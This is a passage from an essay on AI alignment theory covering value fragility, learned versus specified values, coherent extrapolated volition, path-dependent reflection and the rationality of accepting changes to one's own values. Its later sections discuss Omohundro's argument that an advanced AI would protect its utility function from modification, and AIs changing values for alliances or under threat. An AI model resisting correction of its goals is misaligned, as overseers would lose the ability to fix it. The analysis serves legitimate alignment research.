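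Marklund and colleagues then measure in bits how much a proxy reveals about the designer's true preferences. A proxy built from a million-bit description of those preferences can contain at most a million bits of information about them. Under the paper's conditions, a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent would need to contain an impractically large number of bits. A less capable agent could produce something valuable with a flawed objective that would be unsafe for a more capable one. They conclude that the danger comes from competence, and that with a fixed consequentialist objective the only way to avoid catastrophe is to limit what the agent can do.

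Counting bits avoids choosing a measure of distance between values. But the paper focuses on situations where nearly every possible outcome is worth close to nothing and the present is worth a lot more, and much of the pessimism comes from that focus. This description seems right for the set of all possible arrangements of atoms, but less clearly right for the outcomes an AI would actually aim for after learning its objective from people. The best-known reply to Yudkowsky starts from this doubt.

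### Learned values and written ones

In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, questions both halves of the argument. She points out that the usual examples involve someone writing down human values and forgetting an important item, such as consciousness. Someone describing a face might likewise forget to mention nostrils. Machine learning systems instead learn from many examples, and the faces they generate look like faces, including the nostrils. Grace expects learned values to have similarly small inaccuracies but no major omissions.

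In the calculations about friendship and discovery, a system that got the weights slightly wrong lost almost nothing, while one that ignored how the two values fit together lost everything. This suggests that a learned copy could be good enough if learning mostly produces errors in the weights.

The analogy is limited because a system that generates faces is built to produce something typical of its examples, not to maximise a score. When researchers search for the image that an image classifier responds to most strongly, they often get noise and strange patterns that no person would recognise. A commenter on Grace's post similarly objected that any maximiser would find and exploit bugs in its model of human morality. So the face analogy is more encouraging about AIs that imitate good human behaviour than about AIs that search for the highest-scoring future. Marklund and colleagues judge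 an agent's actions directly, so their theorem doesn't cover imitation either.

A learned copy of our values can also be seriously wrong without leaving any of them out. Yudkowsky's discussion of boredom suggests an example. People don't mind breathing the same way every day, but they would mind playing the same level of a video game forever, even if the colours changed slightly each time. An AI that had learned to avoid boredom, but counted each new shade as a new experience, could still fill the future with one game.

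Grace also argues that a flawed copy is fatal only if nobody can correct it. If an AI took over the world suddenly, its mistakes could be permanent, but if AI systems gained influence gradually, people could keep adjusting and replacing them. Companies, political parties and individuals already pursue aims that conflict with the general good, and law and social pressure restrain them, though not always well. The outcome then depends on whether people correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence. Grace thinks that even if the final values were somewhat wrong, we might recognise the result as a wonderful utopia, though not the best one.

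This is a good objection to the step from "value is fragile" to "AI will destroy everything of value", but it doesn't show that value isn't fragile. People would only need to correct an AI's goals in time if the uncorrected goals would lead to disaster.

The robust values hypothesis also includes a different reply, that the core of human values is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is. If so, an AI's copy might match ours in the respects that matter without anybody specifying them. Some people who like this argument doubt that the full range of human values is a natural abstraction, and think something simpler, such as "do what the person means", is a better candidate.

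Modern AI systems learn human concepts well enough to discuss them, but this reply also needs those concepts to guide what the AI does and to hold up in unusual cases. Most people agree that an oak is a tree, but they are less sure about a banana plant, which has no wood, or a bonsai the height of a teacup. An optimiser told to produce as many trees as possible in a small space would grow bonsai. Two learners can therefore share a concept for almost every practical purpose and still disagree about exactly the cases an optimiser would choose.

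*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts part of this worry. It argues that an AI's behaviour in new situations is harder for people to predict if its motives are less like human ones. But it separates this problem from the claim that alien motives lead to disaster, and it describes as somewhat reassuring how well current systems already behave in situations unlike their training. That evidence is relevant, but it comes mostly from systems that couldn't search over whole futures.

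### Would boredom come back by itself?

Some people think Yudkowsky's first case could never happen because any intelligent mind would need something like boredom. A mind that never tried anything new would never find anything better, so a capable optimiser would have to explore.

Yudkowsky answers that an optimiser would explore only as long as exploring was worthwhile. Suppose someone will spend 1,000 evenings in a town with 50 restaurants and cares only about the quality of the food. She might try 20 of them, decide that the others are unlikely to be better, and go back to the best one for the remaining 980 evenings. Most people would get tired of it long before then, however good the food was, because they want some novelty for its own sake. She values novelty only for the information it provides, which she needs less of as time goes on.

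This seems right for a mind that has the world to itself. It is less convincing if many minds are competing, because the environment keeps changing and there is always something to learn. Animals offer some support for this. Parrots and dogs seem to get bored, while spiders apparently don't, and the animals that get bored tend to live longer and rely more on learning. On this view, competition would preserve curiosity even if nobody tried to.

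But competition preserves a trait only while it is useful. It might favour minds that constantly look for better weapons or cheaper energy and take no pleasure in anything they find. It also doesn't protect love of music, or any other value that doesn't help its owner win. And one competitor might eventually win outright, which would end the pressure to keep learning.

The replies weaken the claim that any error would be ruinous. They leave Yudkowsky's original cases largely intact, since a powerful optimiser that lacked an essential value would have no reason to develop it. Developers face an intermediate case, in which a learned copy includes all our values but gets many of them slightly wrong. The theorems don't settle this case, because they either assume what kind of error the copy contains or assume that most outcomes are worthless.

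### If the copy were exact

If an optimiser had an exact copy of a woman's values, including her dislike of living in a world that somebody else has arranged, the future it scored highest would also be the one she ranks highest. Any gentler approach would get her less of what she wants. But she may not have the kind of values that can be copied exactly.

Alexander, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then go to different towns. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to the extreme, though, utilitarianism might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might mean everyone singing hymns in giant cubes made of semiprecious stones.

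The rats would horrify many utilitarians. They might say that "maximise happiness" was only a summary of what they cared about, and that a full statement would lead to a better outcome. They could be right. But if any result they reject counts as proof that the statement was incomplete, then "a correct statement of our values is safe to maximise" is true by definition, and gives no reason to think anyone could produce such a statement.

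People's values also have gaps that an optimiser would have to fill. It would need to know how much any quantity of one thing is worth compared with any quantity of another, and the people in Desvousges's study had no such figure for birds. This rarely matters, because hardly anyone has to choose between birds and something else on that scale. An optimiser that controlled whole galaxies would face such choices constantly, and the figure it used could determine whether the universe consisted mostly of birds. Two sets of figures could both fit everything a person had ever said and done and still lead to completely different futures, in which case there may be no fact about which set is the exact copy of that person's values.

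Values about conduct raise another problem. A designer could turn someone's belief that she must not murder into a limit on what the optimiser may do, instead of telling it to minimise murders. But the optimiser will still look for the best outcome the limit allows, and that will often be one the limit only just allows. If the rule forbids lying, it may choose a set of true statements that leave people with a false belief. An honest person wouldn't want that, because she cares about people not being deceived as well as about saying only true things herself.

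Some values would survive heavy optimisation because they can be fully satisfied. A man who wants a healthy family, a few close friends and interesting work could have nearly all of that with a tiny share of the universe's resources. If he also wants as many people as possible to hear his songs, that wish can never be fully satisfied, and an optimiser would eventually use almost everything to create listeners. He might be perfectly happy with this, since he would still have his family, friends and work, but other people may have wanted those resources for something else.

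Carlsmith raises the possibility that a limited amount of resources would satisfy people's personal and selfish wants, leaving more generous ones to guide how the rest is used. He calls this a convenient assumption, and asks whether developers could give AIs values that can be satisfied in the same way. An AI that got almost everything it wanted from a small share of resources would have much less reason to push its mistakes to extremes.

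## Would people keep their values if they reflected for long enough?

Even an exact copy of a person's values would include some that she will later regret. If an optimiser copied the values of a man who wanted revenge and acted on them immediately, it might carry out a revenge that he would no longer want ten years later. An obvious remedy is to have the system serve people's values on reflection, which are what they would value after more knowledge, thought and self-correction. But reflection also changes people, and nobody knows how much of what a person cares about today would survive it.

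### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers developed this idea well before anyone proposed it for machines. According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of that person would want for him. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew everything about his body and situation would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so that is what's good for him.

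The advisor must advise the person as he is, flaws included. Michael Smith, who defended a related theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994), discusses a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player is so angry that he would lash out as soon as he got close, his perfectly rational self would tell him to leave the court.

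David Lewis's version, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), is about values in general. Lewis thinks that valuing something means wanting to want it, so a heroin user who hates his craving doesn't value heroin. He counts something as a value if people would value it after imagining it as fully as they could. Smith expects fully rational people to end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation, while Lewis allows that they might not.

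All three theories assume that a fully informed version of a person is possible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that this advisor would need to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and that no one person could know all of them this way. An Amish woman who has never known any other life has an experience that somebody who remembers city life can't have. The advisor could live the lives one after another, but the earlier lives would change how the later ones felt. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but we would have no particular reason to trust her reaction to that shock.

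Connie Rosati (1995) adds that anyone who had absorbed all this would be a very different person, and the original person might reasonably ask why she should care what that person wants for her. David Velleman (1988) objects that what the advisor wants may depend on how she learns the facts. A photograph of a slaughterhouse and a table of slaughter figures can convey the same fact but move people very differently, and neither is the correct way to present it.

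Lonnie's case avoids these problems because he lacks only one or two facts and his goal stays the same. They arise when the missing information would change his goal.

### What "coherent" and "extrapolated" are meant to do

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned a similar idea into a goal for a superintelligent AI. The paper begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but Yudkowsky calls B his volition because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

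Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". Extrapolating what someone wants can go well beyond correcting their factual beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition because Fred would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred.

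The clause about growing up together is included because people work out their values by talking to one another. A model of someone thinking alone for a thousand years would poorly predict what that person would become.

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to go wrong in several ways, three of which he named spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred might turn into any of several different people. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred, and it ranges from wishes he would agree with as soon as he heard them to wishes he would find incomprehensible.

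"Coherent" mostly refers to how people's wishes are combined. The AI is supposed to act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree and few people's strongly conflict with them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the proposal, gives an example. If nearly everybody would still object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but they would never agree on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone.

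The proposal also requires less confidence to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

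Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is meant to follow people's current wishes about how their values should change, rather than preserve their current values, and it relies on enough people's values converging. In a forum comment on *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, one sceptic had seen no convincing argument that extrapolated values would be unique, stable or universal. The reply was that people's extrapolated values would probably include a rule against overriding their present ones. If true, that would make CEV less dangerous, but it is a prediction about the result of a process that nobody has run.

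Arbital also addresses the worry that nothing would cohere. It argues that if a method of extrapolation finds no agreement even about paperclips, somebody probably chose a silly method and should think again. A method with that result does look broken. But if people throw out every method that finds disagreement, the agreement found by the surviving method is no evidence that human values converge. Arbital warns of a related danger: after a dozen attempts, the version that finally passes would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. It recommends against making CEV the goal of anyone's first powerful AI.

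### Armstrong's seven steps

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doesn't trust even his own extrapolated volition. In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* he imagines improving himself in stages, with each version choosing the values of the next.

| Version | What bothers him | What he decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He could be more altruistic | To value other people more |
| 2 | He could be more altruistic still | To become a perfect utilitarian towards humans and care more about animals |
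| 3 | He can't see why humans should count for more than animals | To care equally about all sentient creatures |
| 4 | "Sentient" has no clear definition | To care about all living things |
| 5 | Viruses blur the line between living and non-living | To value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty |
| 6 | Anything can be beautiful to the right beholder | To value everything |
| 7 | Animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks | To destroy all life and keep the remaining objects as they are |

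Gandhi gets a million dollars for each pill, whereas Armstrong makes every change because he thinks it will make him better, without being paid or tricked. He claims only that this could happen, and he wants his initial values to win if there is a large conflict.

Armstrong doesn't think he has to respect the seventh version just because it grew out of his own values by steps he approved. He is fairly sure that torture could make him accept any values, so he gives little weight to whether a set of values began with his. If somebody tells him that his wish to be more altruistic leads to the seventh version, he will reconsider the wish.

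Readers disagreed about where the chain goes wrong. One imagined a human showing it to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibits it. The human isn't clever enough to answer and asks to be made a little smarter, and the AI then asks for a rule that determines which upgrades are safe. Another reader chose the first step, because "more altruistic" sounds admirable but doesn't specify who should benefit or how much. A third chose the last step, because it is plainly wrong and the earlier ones at least have reasons behind them.

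Neither answer works very well. Forbidding the first step would also forbid a great deal of ordinary moral improvement. Rejecting only the last step means judging the chain by its outcome. Armstrong wants to do this, but an AI couldn't apply that rule to an outcome nobody has seen yet.

A more promising reply is that a cleverer Armstrong would catch his own mistakes. The fifth version decides to value all worthwhile things, which is circular because it just means valuing whatever is valuable. Several other steps depend on the same bad inference, that two things deserve equal concern if there is no sharp line between them. There is no sharp line between day and night either, but they are still different. Since CEV makes people think better as well as care more, these steps might never happen.

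That deals with this particular chain, but it helps less with chains that have no obvious errors, and the first three versions are close to positions that careful philosophers hold. Intelligence would also help a person find better arguments for the views he was already moving towards.

Other readers denied that the first Armstrong should have a veto at all, because he hasn't heard the arguments yet. One compared him to an 18th-century man who opposes rights for black people because women would be next. The man's prediction is correct, but his horror at the outcome is no argument against it. The same reader pointed out that the first Armstrong's own values may already have implications he would find even more absurd if he worked them out.

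Somebody suggested a compromise in which the first and seventh versions argue, and the seventh version's values count only if the first is honestly persuaded. But "honestly" is hard to define when one party is much cleverer than the other. If the AI could already tell a fair argument from hypnosis in every case, it would have solved much of the problem that CEV was supposed to solve. And if the rules for fair persuasion were strict enough, a committed racist might never be persuaded of anything. Similarly, a six-year-old who learned that she would one day care more about work than play might want to prevent it, and most adults are glad that she can't. Armstrong's then colleagues at Oxford did, however, discuss whether it would be bad for adults to have the preferences of children.

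### When the route decides the result

Reflection is path-dependent if the order in which people consider things affects what they end up valuing. This can happen without a bad argument or a manipulator. Arbital describes somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. She can make her preferences consistent by giving up any one of them.

| Preference she gives up | Ranking she ends up with |
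|---|---|
| Onions over pineapple | Pineapple, mushrooms, onions |
| Pineapple over mushrooms | Mushrooms, onions, pineapple |
| Mushrooms over onions | Onions, pineapple, mushrooms |

Each topping comes first in one of the rankings. If she settles the comparisons one at a time and never reopens a settled one, she will give up her preference in the last one. All three resulting rankings are consistent, and judged by any one of them, the other two look like mistakes. With pizza, it's best to let her choose her own toppings and make sure that none of them is poisonous. Which ranking she ended up with would matter a lot more if the three options were liberty, equality and safety, and the winner determined how an AI ran the world.

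Experience can have the same effect. Most people dislike their first beer. Some keep drinking it, come to enjoy it, and are glad they did, while others stop and never miss it. Both outcomes are stable, and which one a person reaches depends largely on the friends she had as a young adult. Information can have this effect too, as Velleman's point about presentation suggests. One reader of Armstrong's post guessed that a hundred heartwarming stories would make him care more about other people, and that a hundred stories of people being awful to each other would make him care less. An AI helping him "know more" would have to choose an order for the stories, and that order could affect how much he ended up caring.

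Wide agreement at the end of reflection wouldn't remove the worry. The discussion of Armstrong's chain considered a case in which ten trillion moral starting points each lead to one of a thousand end states. If nearly everybody arrives at one of a few end states, the process determines the result more than their starting values do. The commenter gjm asked why this should count as a flaw, since most searches for a best answer have many starting points and few good places to stop.

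Both of them have a point, because truth and brainwashing can each make people converge. Children start with different guesses about seven times eight and end up at 56, and everyone who joins a strict cult may end up with the same views. One way to tell the difference would be to vary the process. People get 56 whether they use counters, a times table or a calculator. If reflecting alone, reflecting in company and reflecting with an altered brain all led to the same few values, that would be decent evidence that the values weren't just a product of the method. If each method led to different values, it would be hard to say that any of them had uncovered what people really valued.

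### No neutral way to choose a procedure

Carlsmith takes this problem further in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). A person who wants to know what she would value on reflection has to decide how long the reflection lasts, whether she does it alone, what she reads first, and whether she may alter her brain. Different choices may well produce different values. She could ask her idealised self which procedure to use, but she would need a procedure to find out what that self thinks.

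Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires the AI to extrapolate people in the way they would wish. This rules out procedures that people would reject on reflection, but it leaves many that people could still endorse after following them. A zealot might endorse a form of reflection that keeps him away from doubters, and he would presumably still endorse it after a thousand years of reflecting that way. An open-minded person's procedure would pass the same test.

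If there were an independent fact about what is valuable, people could at least ask which procedures tend to find it. Carlsmith mostly considers the case where there is no such fact. On his account, a person can still imagine many versions of herself and treat them as advisors. If nearly all of them regret something she is planning, she has a good reason to hesitate. But if they disagree, no further fact determines which of them represents her, so she has to decide for herself what to stand for.

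This seems right to me for ordinary life, where people take advice from several friends without a theory of which friend is authoritative. It is much less helpful to anyone designing an AI, because they have to pick a procedure before the advisors exist.

### Values about things that turn out not to exist

Learning more can also leave a value with nothing to refer to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose utility function scores the states in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model, that model may not contain the old states, and the utility function doesn't score the new ones. De Blanc roughly proposes finding the translation between the two models that best preserves how actions lead from one state to another, and using it to carry the scores across.

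A commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* imagines a woman who values the feeling of heat in her mouth and doesn't know that hot tea and chilli peppers produce it in different ways. When she finds out, she could go on to value high temperature, spiciness, both or neither. She might ask which she would have come to like if she had known from the start, or divide her concern between the two. The commenter thinks she should make that choice, not whoever is extrapolating her values.

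The choice matters little for tea, but a man who has spent his life trying to save his neighbours' souls faces the same kind of choice if he becomes convinced that there are no souls. He might decide that he had cared about his neighbours all along, or that he had cared about obedience to God and now has no purpose. De Blanc's method would favour the translation that best preserves the man's old picture of cause and effect, but he might not endorse that translation.

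### Would a dictator reflect his way to kindness?

Habryka thinks that most of a dictator's cruelty is a way of staying in power, while Thane Ruthenis thinks that some people enjoy cruelty for its own sake. In April 2026, they also disagreed about what reflection would do to a cruel person.

Habryka argues that reaching the top of an autocracy selects mainly for competence and much less for evil, and that people exaggerate the wickedness of foreign leaders. Putin has friends, people he loves, and a sense of beauty that he shares with most humans. If he had no rivals and could learn anything, he would probably want a world full of flourishing people. Habryka is comparing this with an empty universe, or with one shaped by the extrapolated values of a random animal or a current chatbot left to itself. The conclusion is therefore modest, and Habryka agrees that Putin's coherent extrapolated volition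 would be worse than Habryka's by Habryka's own standards.

A vengeful dictator who hated a man called Bob could keep him on the old Earth and torture him for ever. That would be horrible, but everyone else in the cosmos could still live happily. To outweigh the good, the dictator would have to create trillions of new Bobs. Habryka thinks hardly anyone would want that after reflection. A commenter found it easier to imagine, because someone with an obsessive hatred might find that no amount of pain was enough, and once Bob was suffering as much as possible, the only way to hurt him more would be to make copies. Such a person would also see that reflection might weaken his hatred, and would arrange the reflection so that it couldn't.

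Habryka expects a religious zealot's desire for hell to disappear once he learns that there is no God to demand it. Ruthenis raised the possibility that the zealot may by then want hell for its own sake, as part of his picture of a just world, in which case the discovery would not remove the desire. This would be an example of Allport's idea that means turn into ends.

Three weeks later, a reply on the same forum argued that the order of improvements could decide whether someone's values change. Suppose Hitler had gained godlike powers, starting with complete knowledge of economics and psychology. He might have realised that Jews had never caused the things he blamed them for, and his hatred would have lost its basis. If he had first gained the power to modify his own mind, he might have fixed his ideals in place before learning anything, for fear that knowledge would soften him.

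One good objection is that if he hated Jews only because of what he thought they did, making the hatred permanent would be a mistake by his own standards. That's true, but he would need the knowledge to see that. Another objection is that CEV is supposed to consider every order of improvement and treat the disagreement between them as spread, which tells the AI to hold back. This defends Yudkowsky's design, but it wouldn't restrain an actual dictator with an obedient AI, who would improve himself in whatever order he liked.

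The reply conceded that most people would probably turn out well, and that Habryka's conclusion follows if cruel exceptions are rare. Its very rough estimate was that 5% to 50% of people are such exceptions, with a higher share expected among the powerful. Another participant guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, rising to perhaps 10% among those who get to the top. Habryka conceded that some minds would want other people to suffer however long they reflected, and that the argument is much harder to make for someone who actively enjoys torture. Habryka put the chance of that at about 3% for Putin.

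Nobody in the exchange had data behind these percentages. The participants also disagreed about ethics, and psychology can't resolve that disagreement. One participant would prefer no future to a new paradise in which a single person is tortured for as long as physically possible, so even 3% is far too high for him. Habryka considers that kind of position confused.

Zach Stein-Perlman's objection is probably the most important in practice. He doubts that a man like Putin would reflect in the required way. Habryka answers that the future is long, and that somebody who values intelligence would surely make himself smarter at some point in the next thousand years. But a person can become much better at getting what he wants without asking whether he should want it. Habryka also agrees that in most scenarios where Putin ends up in charge, things would go worse than his CEV would suggest.

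### What happens when people actually deliberate

The only available evidence comes from people who reflected for a weekend or, at most, a career. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for several days of moderated discussion, with balanced briefing papers and experts to question. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive issues.

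In Colorado in 2005, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about 60 people discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in small groups. Each group contained only people from liberal Boulder or only people from conservative Colorado Springs. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal, the conservatives were more conservative, and members of each group agreed more with one another.

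The difference is probably due to who took part and what they had read, as we would expect if the procedure matters as much as Carlsmith thinks. But both projects measured opinions on policy after a few hours or days, so they are weak evidence about terminal values.

Moral philosophers have reflected on values for longer than most people. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, support was split roughly three ways between theories based on consequences, on duties and on virtues. Those theories often agree about everyday cases, so the split may exaggerate how much philosophers' values differ. Still, we would expect more agreement if a few decades of careful thought were enough to bring people together.

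There is also direct evidence that the order in which people consider cases affects their judgments. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life. The philosophers' verdicts depended on which version they read first, at least as much as other academics' verdicts did. The effect was no smaller when they were made to wait and encouraged to think about different ways of describing the case, or when they were experts on the question.

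## When is it rational to accept a change to one's own values?

Armstrong's imaginary selves changed their values because each change looked like an improvement to them. People can also change their values in return for something else, such as money, safety or somebody's trust. The obvious standard for judging such a deal is the values a person has when she gets the offer. By that standard she should refuse most changes, but there are exceptions. Even then, a series of changes can each pass the test and still leave her with a result she would have hated at the start.

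### Judging the future by present values

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its utility function from modification, a tendency known as goal preservation. In a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then destroy the things it used to protect, so its love of books gives it a reason to stop the arsonist from changing its goal.

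The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present values. Write V₀ for the values it has now, V₁ and V₂ for the values it will have later, and s₁ and s₂ for the states of the world at those times. An agent that preserves its goals picks the plan with the highest

E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …]

It could instead judge each state by the values it will have when it gets there:

E[V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …]

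Suppose a librarian can either save 1,000 books or take a pill that makes her value specks of dust as she now values books, and her building contains 10,000 specks. The pill is worthless by the first formula, because she doesn't care about dust now. The second formula uses the values she would have after taking it, so it rates the pill ten times better than saving the books. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents that follow the second formula hedonistic, and proves that they will modify themselves. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will never modify itself if it follows a version of the first formula that allows changes only for a definite gain. This result can hold only if nobody else treats the agent differently after the change.

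Gandhi follows the first formula when he refuses a pill that would make him a killer, a case the forum user erratio also discusses in *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (2010). But people sometimes follow something like the second formula. A woman with a taste for expensive wine might gladly take a pill that made her prefer cheap wine, because she only wants to enjoy what she drinks. She would still refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her son, even if it left her content.

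*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can be rational without preserving its goals. Its example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. There was no cake to eat on Monday, and eating cake was no longer her goal on Tuesday, so she never failed to pursue a goal while she had it. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, by one of the same writers, grants that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but maintains that abandoning it isn't irrational.

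A critic in the discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic says she is irrational if she doesn't press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall blue and is ignoring something she must do to get it.

The critic seems right about Marian, since she wants the wall to be blue tomorrow whether or not she still cares about it then. Ronya may be different if cake matters to her only while she has an appetite for it. The paper does show that having a goal doesn't settle whether it matters only while you have it. But there is little doubt that the values people hold most firmly are like Marian's. A mother who thought it wouldn't matter if her son drowned, as long as she had stopped caring by then, would hardly love him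 now.

### Changing in order to be trusted

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) look for cases in which an agent should change its values, judged by the values it has now. They suggest that most of these cases will meet three conditions: the agent expects the change to serve its old values better, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly see what it values. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have little reason to change its values.

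One of their examples is a promise to someone called Alice. Suppose an AI gains 10 if she helps it and loses 4 if it gives her the reward it promised. Once she has helped, the AI has nothing to gain by giving her the reward. Alice can predict this, so she doesn't help, and the AI gets nothing. But if it visibly gives itself a strong enough dislike of breaking promises, she will help and it will give her the reward. It ends up with 10 − 4 = 6 by its original values, even though those values gave no weight to keeping promises.

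Threats work in a similar way. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might give itself a taste for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent itself, and let its enemies see the change. If they believe the change is real, they may leave the agent alone. Miller and colleagues add the case of two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that can't bear to accept less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both agents are like that, they will get nothing.

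Becoming more honest isn't always an advantage, though. In another of their games, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who can't tell which will only raid the fields. If the defender is known to be incapable of lying, it will announce when the castle is strong, and the attacker will leave it alone. But if the defender stays silent, the attacker can infer that the castle is weak and will destroy it. Suppose the defender loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. The honest defender then loses 5 on average, while a known liar loses only 2.

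People can't edit themselves like this, but they reveal what they value through their behaviour. Someone who cares about her friends is easier to trust than someone who treats them well only for her own benefit. A cold but far-sighted person might therefore have a selfish reason to want to become warmer.

### Payment and exchange

Payment is a simpler reason to change, but it works only if the payment serves something the person already values. Erratio also describes Charlie, who is sure that life is terrible and refuses a harmless cure for his depression because he thinks it would leave him with a delusion. One commenter replied that he might be persuaded if he also cared about something else, such as his family, whom his depression harms. (Whether Charlie's present values should have the last word is a separate question.)

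Gandhi has several values too. Suppose his million dollars would save 100 people, and a 1% pill gives him a one in 10,000 chance of ever killing someone. If he wants as few deaths as possible, he should take the pill. If he values not being a killer himself, saving 100 people doesn't settle whether he should take it, because that is a different kind of gain. He would have to decide how much risk of becoming a murderer he could accept to save them, and he may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

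An agent can sometimes gain by giving up a terminal value completely. A commenter on erratio's post imagined Alex, who has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music exists, and Beth, who has a talent for composing but cares only about good paintings. Suppose each could produce ten works a year in the art they are good at and two in the other.

| | Paintings | Pieces of music |
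|---|---|---|
| Each works for their own value | 2 by Beth | 2 by Alex |
| They swap values | 10 by Alex | 10 by Beth |

Given his current values, Alex should want the swap, because it would result in ten pieces of music instead of two and he doesn't mind who composes them. If he wanted to write music himself, the swap would get him nothing.

Alex also needs to be sure before the swap that Beth will go through with it, because afterwards he will love painting and won't care whether she composes anything. They could instead keep their own values and agree to do each other's work, but then each would have to trust the other to keep to the agreement for years. Swapping values makes the agreement unnecessary, because each of them then wants to do the work.

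### The second change

A change that serves an agent's present values can expose it to another that doesn't. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To make an alliance they can both trust, each adopts the same new values, half paperclips and half thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values. With some invented numbers, the paperclip maker's situation looks like this:

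| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by its original values | Value by the shared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Alliance | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| War with the third AI | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Surrender | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 |

The alliance was a good deal by the original values. When the third AI arrives, surrender is the better option by the shared values, so both AIs accept. Through these two agreements, the AI that originally wanted only paperclips has accepted a world with no paperclips.

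Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maker should have added a clause to its first change, forbidding any later change that would be worse by its original values. The clause would make it refuse the surrender, since 0 paperclips is worse than 50. If it added such a clause every time, each new change would have to be an improvement by all of its past values. But a clause like this can make others trust it less. The thumbtack maker might hesitate to join an ally who could drop the thumbtacks whenever that would mean more paperclips.

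Competition could push agents much further. Miller and colleagues point out that if Bill devotes 50% of his concern to not betraying his friends and Cindy devotes 51%, people will prefer Cindy as an ally, other things being equal. If many agents are barely surviving, each has to be as appealing an ally as its best rival, and the share of its concern left for anything else shrinks towards zero. Each concession is rational for an agent that would otherwise die. The agents could all do better by agreeing to limit these concessions, but each would be tempted to cheat.

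### A hundred pills

Gandhi's pills have the same structure, without the rivals or the war. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander supposes that every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor at most five points less pacifist than himself. The original Gandhi, at 100, plans to take five pills, collect $5 million and stop at 95. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is at 95 and is comfortable with 90. At 90 he is comfortable with 85, and he continues in this way until he has $100 million and is killing everyone in sight.

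That Gandhi fails to predict what his successors will choose. Alexander doesn't calculate what a more far-sighted Gandhi would do, but we can work it out by starting at the lowest level and moving up. We assume that each pill removes exactly one point, that every Gandhi wants as much money as possible without ending up more than five points below his current level, and that they all know this about each other.

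| Current level | Where he ends up if he takes a pill | Total drop | Does he take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 1 to 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | No |
| 7 to 11 | 6 | 1 to 5 | Yes |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 96 | 90 | 6 | No |
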